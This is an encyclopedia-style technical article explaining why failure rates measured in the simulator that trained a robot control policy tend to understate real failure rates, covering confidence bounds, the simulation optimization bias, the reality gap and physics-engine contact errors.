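# Simulated failure rates of policies tested in the simulator that trained them

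## What a simulated failure rate measures

A simulated failure rate is the share of runs in a computer simulation that end in a defined failure, such as a robot falling over or a car hitting a pedestrian. Engineers in robotics, driving and aviation use it to judge a control system before they put hardware or people at risk. Very often, a learning algorithm has also trained the control system in that same simulator, over millions of simulated steps, by keeping whatever scored well. The measured rate then tends to be lower than the real one, and more simulated testing does not correct it.

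A policy can fail far more often outside the simulator that trained it. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking controllers for a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, inside three rebuilt versions of a published simulator. At most 0.2% of 512 episodes in those simulators ended in a fall, but the same controllers fell in all 80 episodes in a separate physics model of the robot. Walking in that model was possible, since a controller that the original simulator's developers had trained elsewhere fell there only once in 80 episodes. Singh ran no tests on a real robot, but a smaller gap has appeared on hardware. In *DEXTERA* (2026), a robot closed a laptop in 96% of simulated trials and 30% of real ones.

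### Policies, episodes and failures

A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. It is usually a neural network that takes in joint angles or camera images and outputs motor commands. A *simulator* is a program that takes the current state of the system and an action, and computes the next state. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator as an approximation, with simpler rules for how one state leads to the next and for what the sensors read in a given state. An *episode*, or rollout, is one run from a starting state to a time limit or a failure.

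*Reinforcement learning* is a common way to train such a policy. An algorithm runs the policy in the simulator, gives each step a numerical reward, and adjusts the network so that the total goes up. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to maximize as the expected return:

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

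Here θ is the policy's parameters, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. During training, the average is over simulated episodes and includes none from the real machine, so a trick that raises the return only because the simulator is wrong counts as an improvement.

A simulated failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Counting only falls misses policies that fail by not moving. Singh found two simulators whose policies had a fall rate of zero in the physics model because they stood still and ignored their commands.

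Checking whether a robot has completed its task is easy in an ordinary physics simulator, because the program stores the exact position of every object. It is harder in a *world model*, a simulator that is itself a neural network and may output only images. *PrimeSim* (2026) uses a second network to predict from each generated frame whether the robot has completed the task. This learned judge can also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against grading a final policy with the same learned judge that supplied its training reward, since the policy may have learned to make a cup appear clean without cleaning it.

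Once the failure event is fixed, the failure rate is the number of episodes that end in it, divided by the number of episodes.

### What the confidence interval covers

Say a policy gets through 3,000 simulated episodes without failing once. Its failure rate in the simulator need not be zero, but it is unlikely to be large. If the policy fails with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate still compatible with the record:

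p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a policy completes *n* simulated episodes without a failure, the upper bound on its simulated failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. This approximation, called the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 episodes without a failure, the upper bound is 0.1%.

The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use it when reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. With small samples, the upper bound on the failure rate remains high. *Physical AI* gives exact bounds of 13.9% for 20 clean trials and 5.8% for 50. A lower confidence level requires fewer clean trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies reinforcement learning policies in simulation, needs about 45 clean episodes to show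 with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

When some episodes fail, the interval extends above and below the measured rate and can be very wide. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, gives a margin of about 30 percentage points either way for ten trials of a policy that succeeds half the time. With 100 trials, the margin is still about 10 points.

Simulated episodes are easy to run in large numbers, so this particular uncertainty can be made small. Three million episodes without a failure would lower the bound to one in a million. The surgeon's n patients were real, so that bound applies to the next patient as long as the next patient resembles the earlier ones. Simulated episodes are drawn from the simulator, so p is the rate at which the policy fails there, and the bound applies only to that rate. *Physical AI* makes the general point that such bounds do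 not establish robustness when conditions shift, as they do between a simulator and the world.

Singh's 0.2% fall rate in the training simulator amounts to one fall in 512 episodes, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.9%. The 80 falls in 80 episodes in the other simulator give a 95% lower bound of about 96%. Both bounds are correct, each for its own simulator. A million more episodes in the training simulator would only have made the estimate of the first rate more precise.

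Bounding a policy's real failure rate requires real trials, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) starts from this requirement. It defines the quantity to estimate as the policy's average performance over a distribution of real environments, and examines whether adding many simulated trials can make an estimate based on a few real ones more precise.

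### Three sources of error

Write m for the measured rate, s for the rate the policy would show over endlessly many episodes in the simulator, and r for its rate in reality. The error then splits in two:

r − m = (s − m) + (r − s)

The term s − m arises from running a limited number of episodes. It averages to zero, and its typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes. The confidence interval describes only this term.

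The term r − s does not depend on the number of episodes. Aljalbout and colleagues define a similar quantity, the *performance gap*, as the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. They distinguish it from the *reality gap*, which is the difference between the two environments, whatever policy runs in them. A large reality gap may not affect a policy that never depends on the parts of the simulator that are wrong. Because the performance gap is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether the simulator overstates or understates performance. That direction is most of what matters for a failure rate, because overstating failures wastes effort, while understating them gets machines broken or people hurt.

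There are two reasons r and s can disagree. One is that the simulator differs from reality. For example, its friction may be wrong, or its rendered images may not look like a real kitchen. Such errors can raise the simulated failure rate as easily as lower it. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports a case where they raised it, for general-purpose robot policies that its developers brought into a simulator for testing. On a dish-stacking task, the policy π0 succeeded in 100% of real trials but 34% of simulated ones. Someone who trusted its simulated failure rate of 66% would have rejected it. Its successor, π0.5, succeeded in 100% of real trials and 64% of simulated ones, and a third policy, GR00T N1.6, succeeded in 40% and 0%. All three also did worse in simulation on a second task, putting away a marker.

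Selection is another reason a simulated failure rate can understate the real one. Training compares a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps the ones that score best in the simulator. Some score well because they are good and others because of errors in the simulator, and the training algorithm can't distinguish between them. The simulator's errors on the trained policy are therefore not random. They tend to make the policy look better than it is, because training selected it partly on the basis of those errors.

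*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a swimming robot fish, suggests that "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward." Its simple fluid model was trustworthy for moderate movements, but a policy with direct control of the motor went beyond that range, commanding a rapid oscillation that the motor does not reproduce. The researchers never ran this policy on the fish, and they present the general lesson as one interpretation of their results, not a proof.

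Better evidence comes from comparing policies of different origins in one simulator. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) collected 1,021 control programs for groups of small robots and checked how well the simulator used to design them had predicted their scores on the real machines. For programs designed by people, the typical prediction was off by a bit under a third of the real score. Neural networks that an evolutionary algorithm had optimized in the simulator did well there but poorly in reality, and the typical prediction for them was off by about five times the real score. (The paper reports these errors as median squared relative errors of 0.08 and almost 26.)

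Another group of programs was also optimized automatically in the same simulator, but the algorithm could only combine modules into simple decision structures. The predictions for these programs were about as accurate as those for the human designs. Optimizing in a flawed simulator seems to produce a large error only when the policy has enough freedom to exploit the flaws, as a neural network that controls every motor command does.

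*DEXTERA* provides similar evidence for robot arms and hands. Policies trained only on simulated data averaged 62.4% success in simulation and 29.2% on hardware. After a limited number of real demonstrations were added to the training data, the averages were 67.3% in simulation and 61.9% on hardware. The gap shrank from 33 points to about 5, so it cannot have been a fixed property of the simulator. Selection doesn't explain all of the change, since the real demonstrations also taught the policies something about the tasks.

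It therefore matters a great deal whether a policy was trained in a simulator or only tested there. *PrimeSim* examines the two cases separately for its world model. One experiment compares the success rates of fixed policies in the world model with their success rates in a conventional simulator. Another trains a policy further inside the world model, then measures the result in both. A good match in the first experiment doesn't guarantee one in the second, because further training may steer the policy toward the situations where the world model is wrong.

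Robotics teams often train and test a policy in the same simulator. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes how teams settle on a single "validation sim" that has to support training and also represent the hardware faithfully enough to check the result. Once that simulator is mature, supporting another often takes too much engineering work, a situation the paper calls simulator lock-in. The easiest failure rate to obtain is then the one from the training simulator.

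### The reality gap

The worry is older than deep learning. In the 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics bred robot controllers by starting with a population of random neural networks, scoring each one, letting the better ones reproduce with mutations, and repeating the process. This was so slow on real robots that most of it had to be done in simulation. In 1992, the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned of "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones.

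The term *reality gap* comes from this field. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested for this gap with Khepera, a two-wheeled robot under six centimetres across. They evolved controllers in a simulator with no random noise, with the noise level they had measured on the robot, and with twice that level, then loaded the controllers onto the real robot.

One of the noise-free controllers is still one of the clearest examples of simulator exploitation. Its task was to cover ground quickly without hitting anything. Without noise, the simulated robot reacted identically every time, so evolution found a high-scoring controller that turned by exactly ninety degrees and circled the room forever. The real robot never turned by exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off the circuit. It then hit objects because the network couldn't detect them on one side, which had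 never been necessary in simulation.

On average, behaviour in simulation and reality matched best when the simulator used the measured noise level, although the researchers scored the match subjectively and did five evolutionary runs per setting. One controller from a simulator with double that noise relied on random jumps in its sensor readings to move forward. On the real robot, where there were fewer jumps, it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

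*20 Years of Reality Gap*, a later look back at the field, notes that researchers had often regarded simulators as a "temporary evil" but still ran most experiments in them. It argues for simulators that estimate the confidence of their results, so that the search for a policy can avoid behaviours they simulate inaccurately.

*Domain randomization*, a modern successor to Jakobi's noise, trains a policy over many random settings of a simulator's parameters, such as mass and friction, instead of a single best guess. A policy that does well across the whole range cannot depend on one exact value, and researchers hope the real values fall within that range.

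Randomizing the simulator during training can make a large difference. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), a digging policy trained with randomization succeeded more than 90% of the time both in a second simulator with more accurate soil and on a real excavator. A version without the main randomization stayed below 20%. But the randomized policy is still selected for its performance in simulation, over a sample of simulators instead of one. Muratore and colleagues analyse this setting and find that the simulated scores are still optimistic. The best score on the sampled simulators is expected to exceed the best score truly attainable, and they call this expected excess the *simulation optimization bias*.

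## Why training in a simulator turns its errors into optimism

The simulation optimization bias appears even if the simulator's errors average out to zero for each policy, because training selects policies partly for errors that make them look better. Muratore and colleagues define the bias exactly, and a short proof shows that it is never negative.

### The definition and the proof

In their theory, ξ stands for the simulator settings that domain randomization draws from a probability distribution. J(θ, ξ) is the expected return, in simulator ξ, of the policy with parameters θ. That policy's true score is its average over the whole distribution:

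J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)]

Nobody can train on infinitely many simulators. Training uses n of them, ξ₁ to ξₙ, and maximizes the average score on that sample:

Ĵₙ(θ) = [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)] / n

Let θ* be the policy with the highest true score, and θₙ the policy with the highest score on the sample. The simulation optimization bias is

b = E[Ĵₙ(θₙ)] − J(θ*)

where the expectation is over the random draw of the n simulators.

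The proof uses *Jensen's inequality*: for a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least the function's value at the average. Taking the maximum of a set of scores is a convex function of those scores, so

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ max E[Ĵₙ(θ)] = max J(θ)

with each maximum running over all policies θ. The equality holds because the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the true score for any policy fixed in advance. The left-hand side is E[Ĵₙ(θₙ)] and the right-hand side is J(θ*), so b cannot be negative.

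The argument also works without convexity. Training could have picked θ*, so on every sample the winning score is at least as high as the score of θ*. Over many samples, the score of θ* averages J(θ*), so the winning score averages at least J(θ*).

A second inequality leads from the best attainable score to the policy that the team actually has. By definition no policy has a true score above J(θ*), and that includes θₙ. Therefore:

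E[Ĵₙ(θₙ)] ≥ J(θ*) ≥ E[J(θₙ)]

On average, then, a trained policy's score on its own training simulators is at least as high as its true score. The overstatement has two parts: the simulated score is higher than the best true score any policy can achieve, and the trained policy's true score is lower than that best.

For failure rates the signs flip. Let F(θ) be a policy's failure rate over the whole distribution of simulators and F̂ₙ(θ) its rate on the sample, and suppose that training minimizes F̂ₙ. With θ* now the policy that truly fails least, the chain becomes:

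E[F̂ₙ(θₙ)] ≤ F(θ*) ≤ E[F(θₙ)]

The chain applies to whatever quantity training optimizes. Most training maximizes a reward in which a fall or a collision is one term among several, so the failure rate is optimistic only to the extent that the reward penalizes failures. The chain also holds only on average, so one draw of unusually harsh simulators can make a trained policy look worse than it is.

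Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a catapult that is about to launch a passenger straight up on either Mars or Venus. The passenger wants to fly as low as possible but doesn't know which planet it is, and can only choose how far to extend the spring. When the spring setting is optimized on 30 random draws of the planet, the average height on those draws comes out about 0.9 metres lower than the best average truly attainable. This happens because a sample of 30 usually contains a few too many draws of one planet, and the chosen setting suits that mix.

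The planets differ in gravity, in the stiffness of the spring and in how far the spring is already extended. Only the difference in pre-extension causes the bias. The bias is zero whenever the same policy is best in every sample. If the pre-extension were the same on both planets, one setting would give a height of zero on both, and no other setting could do better in any sample, however much gravity varied.

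Adding simulators to the sample never increases the bias on average. A policy's mean score over n + 1 simulators equals the mean of n + 1 averages over n simulators, each leaving out a different simulator. Picking the best policy separately for each of these averages gives at least as high a mean as picking one policy for all of them. The expected winning score therefore falls or stays level as n grows.

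Training in one fixed simulator is the case n = 1, where the bias is largest. Muratore and colleagues trained policies to balance a ball on a tilting plate and a pole on a moving cart, using a single model of each machine with the manufacturer's values. The policies solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained on randomized simulators mostly succeeded on the hardware. This fits the theory, though a policy trained with randomization also learns to cope with variation, which would help it on real hardware regardless of any bias.

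### Earlier forms of the result

Roboticists took this mathematics from operations research, the study of planning and resource allocation. Muratore and colleagues build on Hobbs and Hepenstal (1989), who showed that optimizing with uncertain parameters gives optimistic results even if the parameter estimates are unbiased.

Ten years later, Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs*, proved that the bias exists and shrinks as the sample grows. A stochastic program is a problem where a planner must make a decision before learning something that affects its cost. One of their test problems was to position a freight carrier's vehicles before the day's orders came in. An optimizer working from a sample has to hedge only against the sets of orders in that sample, while a good plan must hedge against every set that might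 arrive. Mak and colleagues attribute the optimism to this "inside information".

The proof doesn't require the problem to be convex or smooth. This matters for robotics because the return of a neural network policy is usually neither convex nor smooth in the policy's parameters.

The best-known form, which Smith and Winkler (2006) called the *optimizer's curse*, comes from business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. With three options that are all truly worth zero, and independent estimates with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect to overestimate the chosen option by that amount.

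### A thousand equally good policies

The effect on a failure rate can be much larger, because failure rates vary by factors of ten or a hundred. Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate policies, each with a true failure rate of 1% of episodes. The simulator's error in the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and is independent across candidates. One standard deviation is a factor of about 3.2, so roughly two thirds of the candidates have simulated failure rates between 0.32% and 3.2%. About half of all the candidates look better than they are, and the rest look worse.

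The team picks the candidate with the lowest simulated failure rate. The lowest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. Here that is 1.62 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of about 40, so the chosen policy fails about 0.024% of the time in the simulator. In reality it fails 1% of the time, like every other candidate, so the search has lowered only the simulated rate.

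Running more episodes doesn't help. After a million, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.021% to 0.027%, far below the real 1%.

With fewer episodes, chance in the episodes also affects which candidate wins the selection. If each of the 1,000 candidates ran 1,000 episodes, about 34 would finish without a failure. The rule of three would give each of those an upper bound of 0.3%, well under the true failure rate of 1%.

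Now suppose the team runs the chosen policy in a second simulator whose errors have the same spread but are independent of the first simulator's. Favourable errors in the first simulator then don't affect the reading in the second, and the median reading is 1%. A single reading is no longer biased towards optimism, but it is still imprecise, since 95% of such readings would fall between about 0.1% and 10%.

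If the two simulators' errors correlate at 0.5, the second reproduces, on average, half of the first's error on the logarithmic scale. The median simulated failure rate is then about 0.16%, still only about a sixth of the true rate. At a correlation of 0.9, it would be about 0.035%, hardly better than the original figure. Simulators that use the same contact model, or the same wrong measurement of a robot's mass, will have correlated errors even if different people wrote them.

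The second simulator also loses its value as a check once the team uses it to select policies. If the team ran all 1,000 candidates in both simulators and kept the one with the lowest average failure rate (averaged on a logarithmic scale), the winner's average would be about 14 times too low, even if the two simulators' errors were independent.

### Errors that all the training simulators share

The "true" score J(θ) in the proof is an average over the distribution that produced the training simulators, so the theorem applies to a real machine only if reality is one more draw from that distribution. Muratore and colleagues limit their own guarantee in the same way. Their training algorithm, SPOTA, bounds how much performance a policy might lose in another simulator from the same distribution.

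The theorem therefore does not cover an error shared by every simulator in the distribution. If all of them treat a robot's legs as perfectly rigid, randomizing mass and friction will never produce a leg that bends, and a gait that works only on rigid legs will score well in every sample. Increasing n reduces the simulation optimization bias towards zero but does not reduce this error.

The example of the 1,000 policies shows how large the remaining bias can be. Suppose the team scores every policy in many simulators and averages the logarithms of the failure rates, and the errors of any two simulators correlate at 0.5. Averaging removes the independent half of the error variance, and with it any bias relative to the distribution of simulators, but the shared half remains. However many simulators the team adds, the policy that looks best still has an estimated failure rate of about 0.07%,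 which is about 14 times too low.

Testing on new draws has the same limit. *Unbiased Estimation of the Value of an Optimized Policy* (Portugaly and Pfeiffer, 2018) describes work at Bing Ads on a version of the problem in which a company runs a randomized trial and uses the results to build a rule for deciding which customers should get a treatment. Estimating the rule's value from the same results generally gives a biased answer. Portugaly and Pfeiffer instead train many versions of the rule, each on a random resample of the data, and decide whether to treat each customer using only the versions trained without that customer's data. They prove that this removes the bias.

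A simpler method is to score the finished policy in freshly drawn simulators, which gives a robotics team an unbiased estimate of J(θₙ), the policy's average score over the distribution. But if every simulator in the distribution has rigid legs, the fresh ones will too, so the estimate won't show how the policy performs on legs that flex.

If all the simulators share an error that makes the task harder than it is, a trained policy may fail less often in reality than in training. Selection still biases the simulated score toward optimism, but the shared error biases it toward pessimism, so the simulated failure rate can be either too low or too high.

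### Longer training and worse real performance

Picking the luckiest of the 1,000 candidates made the simulated score too high but didn't make the policy any worse, because the candidates were all equally good in reality. Real training may also make the policy worse, because it can replace behaviour that works on the robot with behaviour that scores better in the simulator.

*Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software* (Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues, 2016) tested for this with a swarm of 20 e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots. The swarm had four minutes to gather on either of two black circles on the floor, and its score was the share of robots on the more crowded circle at the end. A neural network with 50 adjustable parameters controlled each robot. An evolutionary algorithm kept a population of 100 networks, tested each ten times in simulation,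 kept the best 20 unchanged and filled the other 80 places with mutated copies.

The researchers ran this process 30 times, for 256 rounds each, and saved the best network after rounds 4, 16, 64 and 256. They tested every saved network once in simulation and once on the real swarm. An automatic tracking system scored the real runs and drove the robots to their random starting positions, to keep human judgement out of the result.

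Training for 256 rounds instead of 64 added 192,000 simulated trials per run. This raised average performance in simulation but lowered it on the real robot swarm. Both changes were statistically significant at the 95% level.

Birattari and colleagues call this *overdesign*, by analogy with *overfitting*, in which a model trained for too long gets better on its training data and worse on new data. They describe the result as preliminary, since it covers one design method and one task. They compared only scores, so the experiment doesn't show which behaviours the later networks had adopted or what error in the simulator rewarded them. Still, it is direct evidence that the real score can fall. The proof leaves this open, because the gap between simulated and real scores can also widen while the real score stays level or improves.

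Stopping training early is a standard remedy for overfitting in machine learning, and Birattari and colleagues suggest that something similar could help here. But the simulated score was still rising after real performance had begun to fall, so it couldn't have shown when to stop. A team would need to test policies on real robots during training, or at least in a simulator with different errors.

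### When the bias is small

In the 1,000-policy example, the bias depends on the number of candidates and even more on the size of the simulator's errors. The table gives the typical simulated failure rate of the best-looking candidate when every candidate truly fails 1% of the time. The error sizes are standard deviations of the base-10 logarithm.

| Number of candidates | Error size 0.5 | Error size 0.1 |
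|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 0.70% |
| 100 | 0.056% | 0.56% |
| 1,000 | 0.024% | 0.47% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0037% | 0.33% |

With a single candidate there is no selection, so the simulator's error is as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. Optimism grows fastest over the first few candidates. With the larger errors, going from one candidate to ten lowers the selected candidate's simulated failure rate about sixfold, while going from 100 to 1,000 only a little more than halves it. With errors of 0.1, a factor of about 1.26, even the best-looking of a million candidates has a true failure rate only three times its simulated one.

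Reinforcement learning changes one network gradually, so each version behaves much like the one before it and benefits from much the same errors. Because these versions aren't independent candidates, the effective number of candidates is closer to the number of distinct behaviours the search can reach, which nobody knows how to count for a large network. Short training runs reach fewer of them, as do restricted policies like the module-based swarm programs discussed earlier.

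Large differences in true quality also reduce the disappointment. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated it for three options as the true values move apart. When the values are equal, the disappointment is 0.85. It falls to 0.54 when they are one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, and to 0.07 at three standard deviations, where the analyst picks the truly best option 98% of the time. The original figure for one standard deviation was much lower, at 0.22.

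Real policies differ, so the example with equal candidates is a worst case in this respect. Suppose instead that the 1,000 true failure rates are centered on 1% and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as the simulator's error. The best-looking policy would then have a simulated rate of about 0.005% and a true rate of about 0.07%. Its true rate would be about 14 times lower than the typical policy's, and the simulator would understate it by another factor of 14.

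Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which they describe as disciplined skepticism. It combines each estimate with a prior belief about how much the true values vary, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. In the case just described, exactly half of the apparent improvement on the logarithmic scale is real, so the correction would halve that improvement and give an estimate of 0.07%. To apply it, the team has to know the size of the simulator's errors, which it can learn only by comparing simulated results with real ones.

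The bias is also small when the simulator's errors don't depend on what the policy does. If a fault in a simulated warehouse ends 1% of episodes at random, the simulated failure rate is wrong, but training can't exploit the error because no behaviour avoids it or benefits from it. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the robot's images badly, but it can still give the correct value for every policy.

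### Fitting a simulator to the policies trained in it

That example suggests fitting simulators differently. Engineers usually adjust a simulator, or train a neural network to act as one, to predict the next state as accurately as possible on average over recorded data. But a policy trained in it may spend most of its time in situations that were rare in that data. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

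Small errors can add up to large ones over an episode. Dann and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's real and simulated value by

R / (1 − γ)² × ε

where R is the largest reward per step, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest one-step error, meaning the biggest difference between the probabilities that reality and the simulator give to any event at the next step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100. An ε of just 0.01 already makes the bound equal to 100, so it rules out nothing. This is a worst case, but training is a search for policies whose simulated value is unusually high, which makes worst cases more relevant than they would be for a policy chosen in advance.

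Their alternative is to treat the fitting of a simulator as a game. One player chooses a policy that makes the gap between real and simulated value as large as possible, and the other adjusts the simulator to make that largest gap as small as possible:

min over simulators of max over policies of |V(real) − V(simulated)|

V is the policy's expected return in each environment. If the largest gap is small, the simulated score is nearly right for every policy the theory considers, including one that training selected for its high score.

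Dann and colleagues show that ordinary reinforcement learning can approximately find the worst policy. They define an *Error-MDP*, an environment with the real system's dynamics in which the reward at each step is the simulator's prediction error there. A policy that does well in it visits the places where the simulator is most wrong. They prove that the highest return in this environment, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the largest gap. Their algorithm collects real data with such a policy, refits the simulator to that data, and repeats.

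On five standard control problems, this reduced prediction error in the sensitive regions, such as foot contacts and joint limits, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with a conventionally fitted simulator. For the simulated pendulum, the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the sensitive region fell from 0.178 to 0.081. The conventional simulator was fitted only to the initial data, which deliberately underrepresented the sensitive regions, so part of the gain comes from better data and not from the new objective.

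In an experiment that bears more directly on failure rates, Dann and colleagues fitted simulators for four tasks by both methods, trained new policies entirely inside them, and then ran the policies in the original environment. Policies from the game-fitted simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while policies from the conventional ones failed on three. The original environment was also a physics simulator, so the experiment shows that game-based fitting can correct one simulator's errors in modeling another. Doing the same for a physical robot would require deliberately putting the robot in the situations its simulator predicts least accurately.

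*Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) tunes the simulator directly for the real performance of the policy trained in it. An inner loop trains a policy in the simulator, and an outer loop runs that policy in the real environment and records its return. The method then calculates how a small change in each simulator setting would change the trained policy, and moves the settings in the direction that raises the real return.

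Anand and colleagues require only that the best action in the simulator is also the best action in reality. A simulator that meets this condition could produce a good policy but a useless failure rate, because it can still be far off about how often the action fails. Many different simulator settings may produce the same policy, and the researchers suggest choosing the ones that also predict the real system best. So far they have tried the method only on simple simulated examples.

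## Errors in simulated physics

Physics engines, the programs that compute how simulated bodies move, contain many errors that a policy can trigger to raise its score. Some come from advancing time in steps, some from calculating contact between bodies, and others from rules that programmers added for convenience, such as letting a character slide along a wall it has run into.

### Energy from coarse time steps

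Real motion is continuous, but an engine computes it in steps, often of a few milliseconds. At each step it adds up the forces on every body, works out the accelerations, and updates the velocities and positions. The simplest scheme, the *Euler method*, treats velocity and force as constant during the step. For a body of unit mass on a frictionless spring, with position x, velocity v and step length h, it computes

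new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. A real spring of this kind conserves its energy, ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting the new values into that formula shows that the Euler method instead multiplies the energy by 1 + h²ω² at every step. With steps of one millisecond, a body that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy per second, which a little friction would hide. If it vibrates ten times a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold per second.

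A search for speed can produce creatures that vibrate rapidly to exploit errors in the simulator. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with bodies and controllers that evolved together. His simulator first used the Euler method, which worked well for ordinary motion. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that some of the swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

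Some odd results of this kind come from the scoring rather than from wrong physics. When Sims scored creatures on land by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. A real tower would also fall over, so the simulated physics was not at fault. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

In a later project on soft robots, the simulator adjusted its step length automatically. To save computation, it took longer steps for bodies made of fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, partly because the simulator tested such bodies less accurately. The steps were so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine detected a collision. The engine then pushed them back out, which added energy, so the robots vibrated and drifted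 quickly across the floor.

### How engines handle contact

That upward push is a typical contact error. Two laws describe contact between rigid bodies. The *Signorini condition* relates the gap g between two bodies to the force f that pushes them apart:

g ≥ 0, f ≥ 0, g × f = 0

In rigid contact, bodies never overlap, and they push on each other only when they touch and never pull. *Coulomb's law* limits friction to μf, where μ is the friction coefficient and f is the force pressing the bodies together. The bodies slide when holding them in place would take more friction than that. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), a comparison of how engines implement these laws, found that some common approximations can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality.

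Engines approximate because the exact laws are hard to compute. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) explains that the exact laws lead to nonconvex problems, while relaxed versions always have a single solution that a solver can find. But the relaxed versions also produce behaviour that no real object shows. Sliding objects may lift off the surface, and grasped objects may slowly slip out of the hand.

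MuJoCo, an engine many reinforcement learning researchers use, relaxes the laws in this way. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and their simulators, explains that a resting body in such a model sinks into its support by a distance equal to the load times the softness of the contact. A sliding contact can also carry force across a gap. In a drop test with the humanoid robot Atlas, the overlap in MuJoCo reached tens of millimetres.

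Other engines simplify friction. Coulomb's law limits friction to μf, the friction coefficient times the normal force, in every direction along a surface, so the possible forces fill a circle. Many engines replace this circle with a polygon. If an engine limits each of the two force components along the surface to μf separately, it allows up to √2 × μf along the diagonal, 41% more than Coulomb's limit. A policy that pulls in that direction can hold a simulated object that would slip from a real gripper.

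Excess grip may also lead a policy to learn the wrong technique. *Real-IKEA* (2026) calls this a "friction trap" and describes an experiment intended to show that accurate contact geometry and calibrated resistance get a policy out of it. The policy should then open a drawer by using the object's shape.

Policies can gain more by making simulated objects overlap. Some of Sims's jumping creatures evolved to knock the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. In assembly tasks, a policy could score a success by forcing a peg partly through the side of its hole. *IndustReal* (2023), a project on training robots to assemble parts, treats some overlap as unavoidable in simulations with a lot of contact and warns that policies can exploit it.

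Its remedy uses a separate program to measure the deepest overlap in each episode. Training ignores the episode's reward if that overlap exceeds one millimetre, and otherwise gives the reward more weight the shallower the overlap is. On a peg-insertion task, this method was the best of those tested at both avoiding overlap and learning the task.

A team can do this only if it measures the overlap between simulated objects, which engines rarely report. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that the paper introducing Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator for robot learning, never uses the word "penetration". The review calls this a gap in documentation rather than capability, since NVIDIA's assembly benchmark computes penetration depth.

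Contact errors can appear even in simple scenes. *A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026) compares MuJoCo with a new engine in a scene where a small sphere pushes a block. After an oblique impact, the block in MuJoCo repeatedly sank into the ground, and its kinetic energy rose sharply. The new engine's developers ran the comparison and chose the scenes, and they did not test a trained policy.

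### Contact errors that cause failures

A physics engine can also make a policy look worse than it is. In the benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, some tasks require a robot to put an object into a thin-walled container. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the engine, NVIDIA's PhysX, often threw the object back out. A fixed threshold in its collision detection made it report an overlap of about two centimetres between a can and a basket wall that were not touching. PhysX then removed the whole overlap in one four-millisecond step, which requires a speed of about five metres per second. In one episode, a can accelerated from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

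With a smaller threshold, the policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on these tasks, compared with 89 before. RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations had failed in the same way, so training was not the cause. The error also changed how five policies ranked against each other. The repaired engine ranked them in the same order as tests on a real robot, while the original engine put a different policy first.

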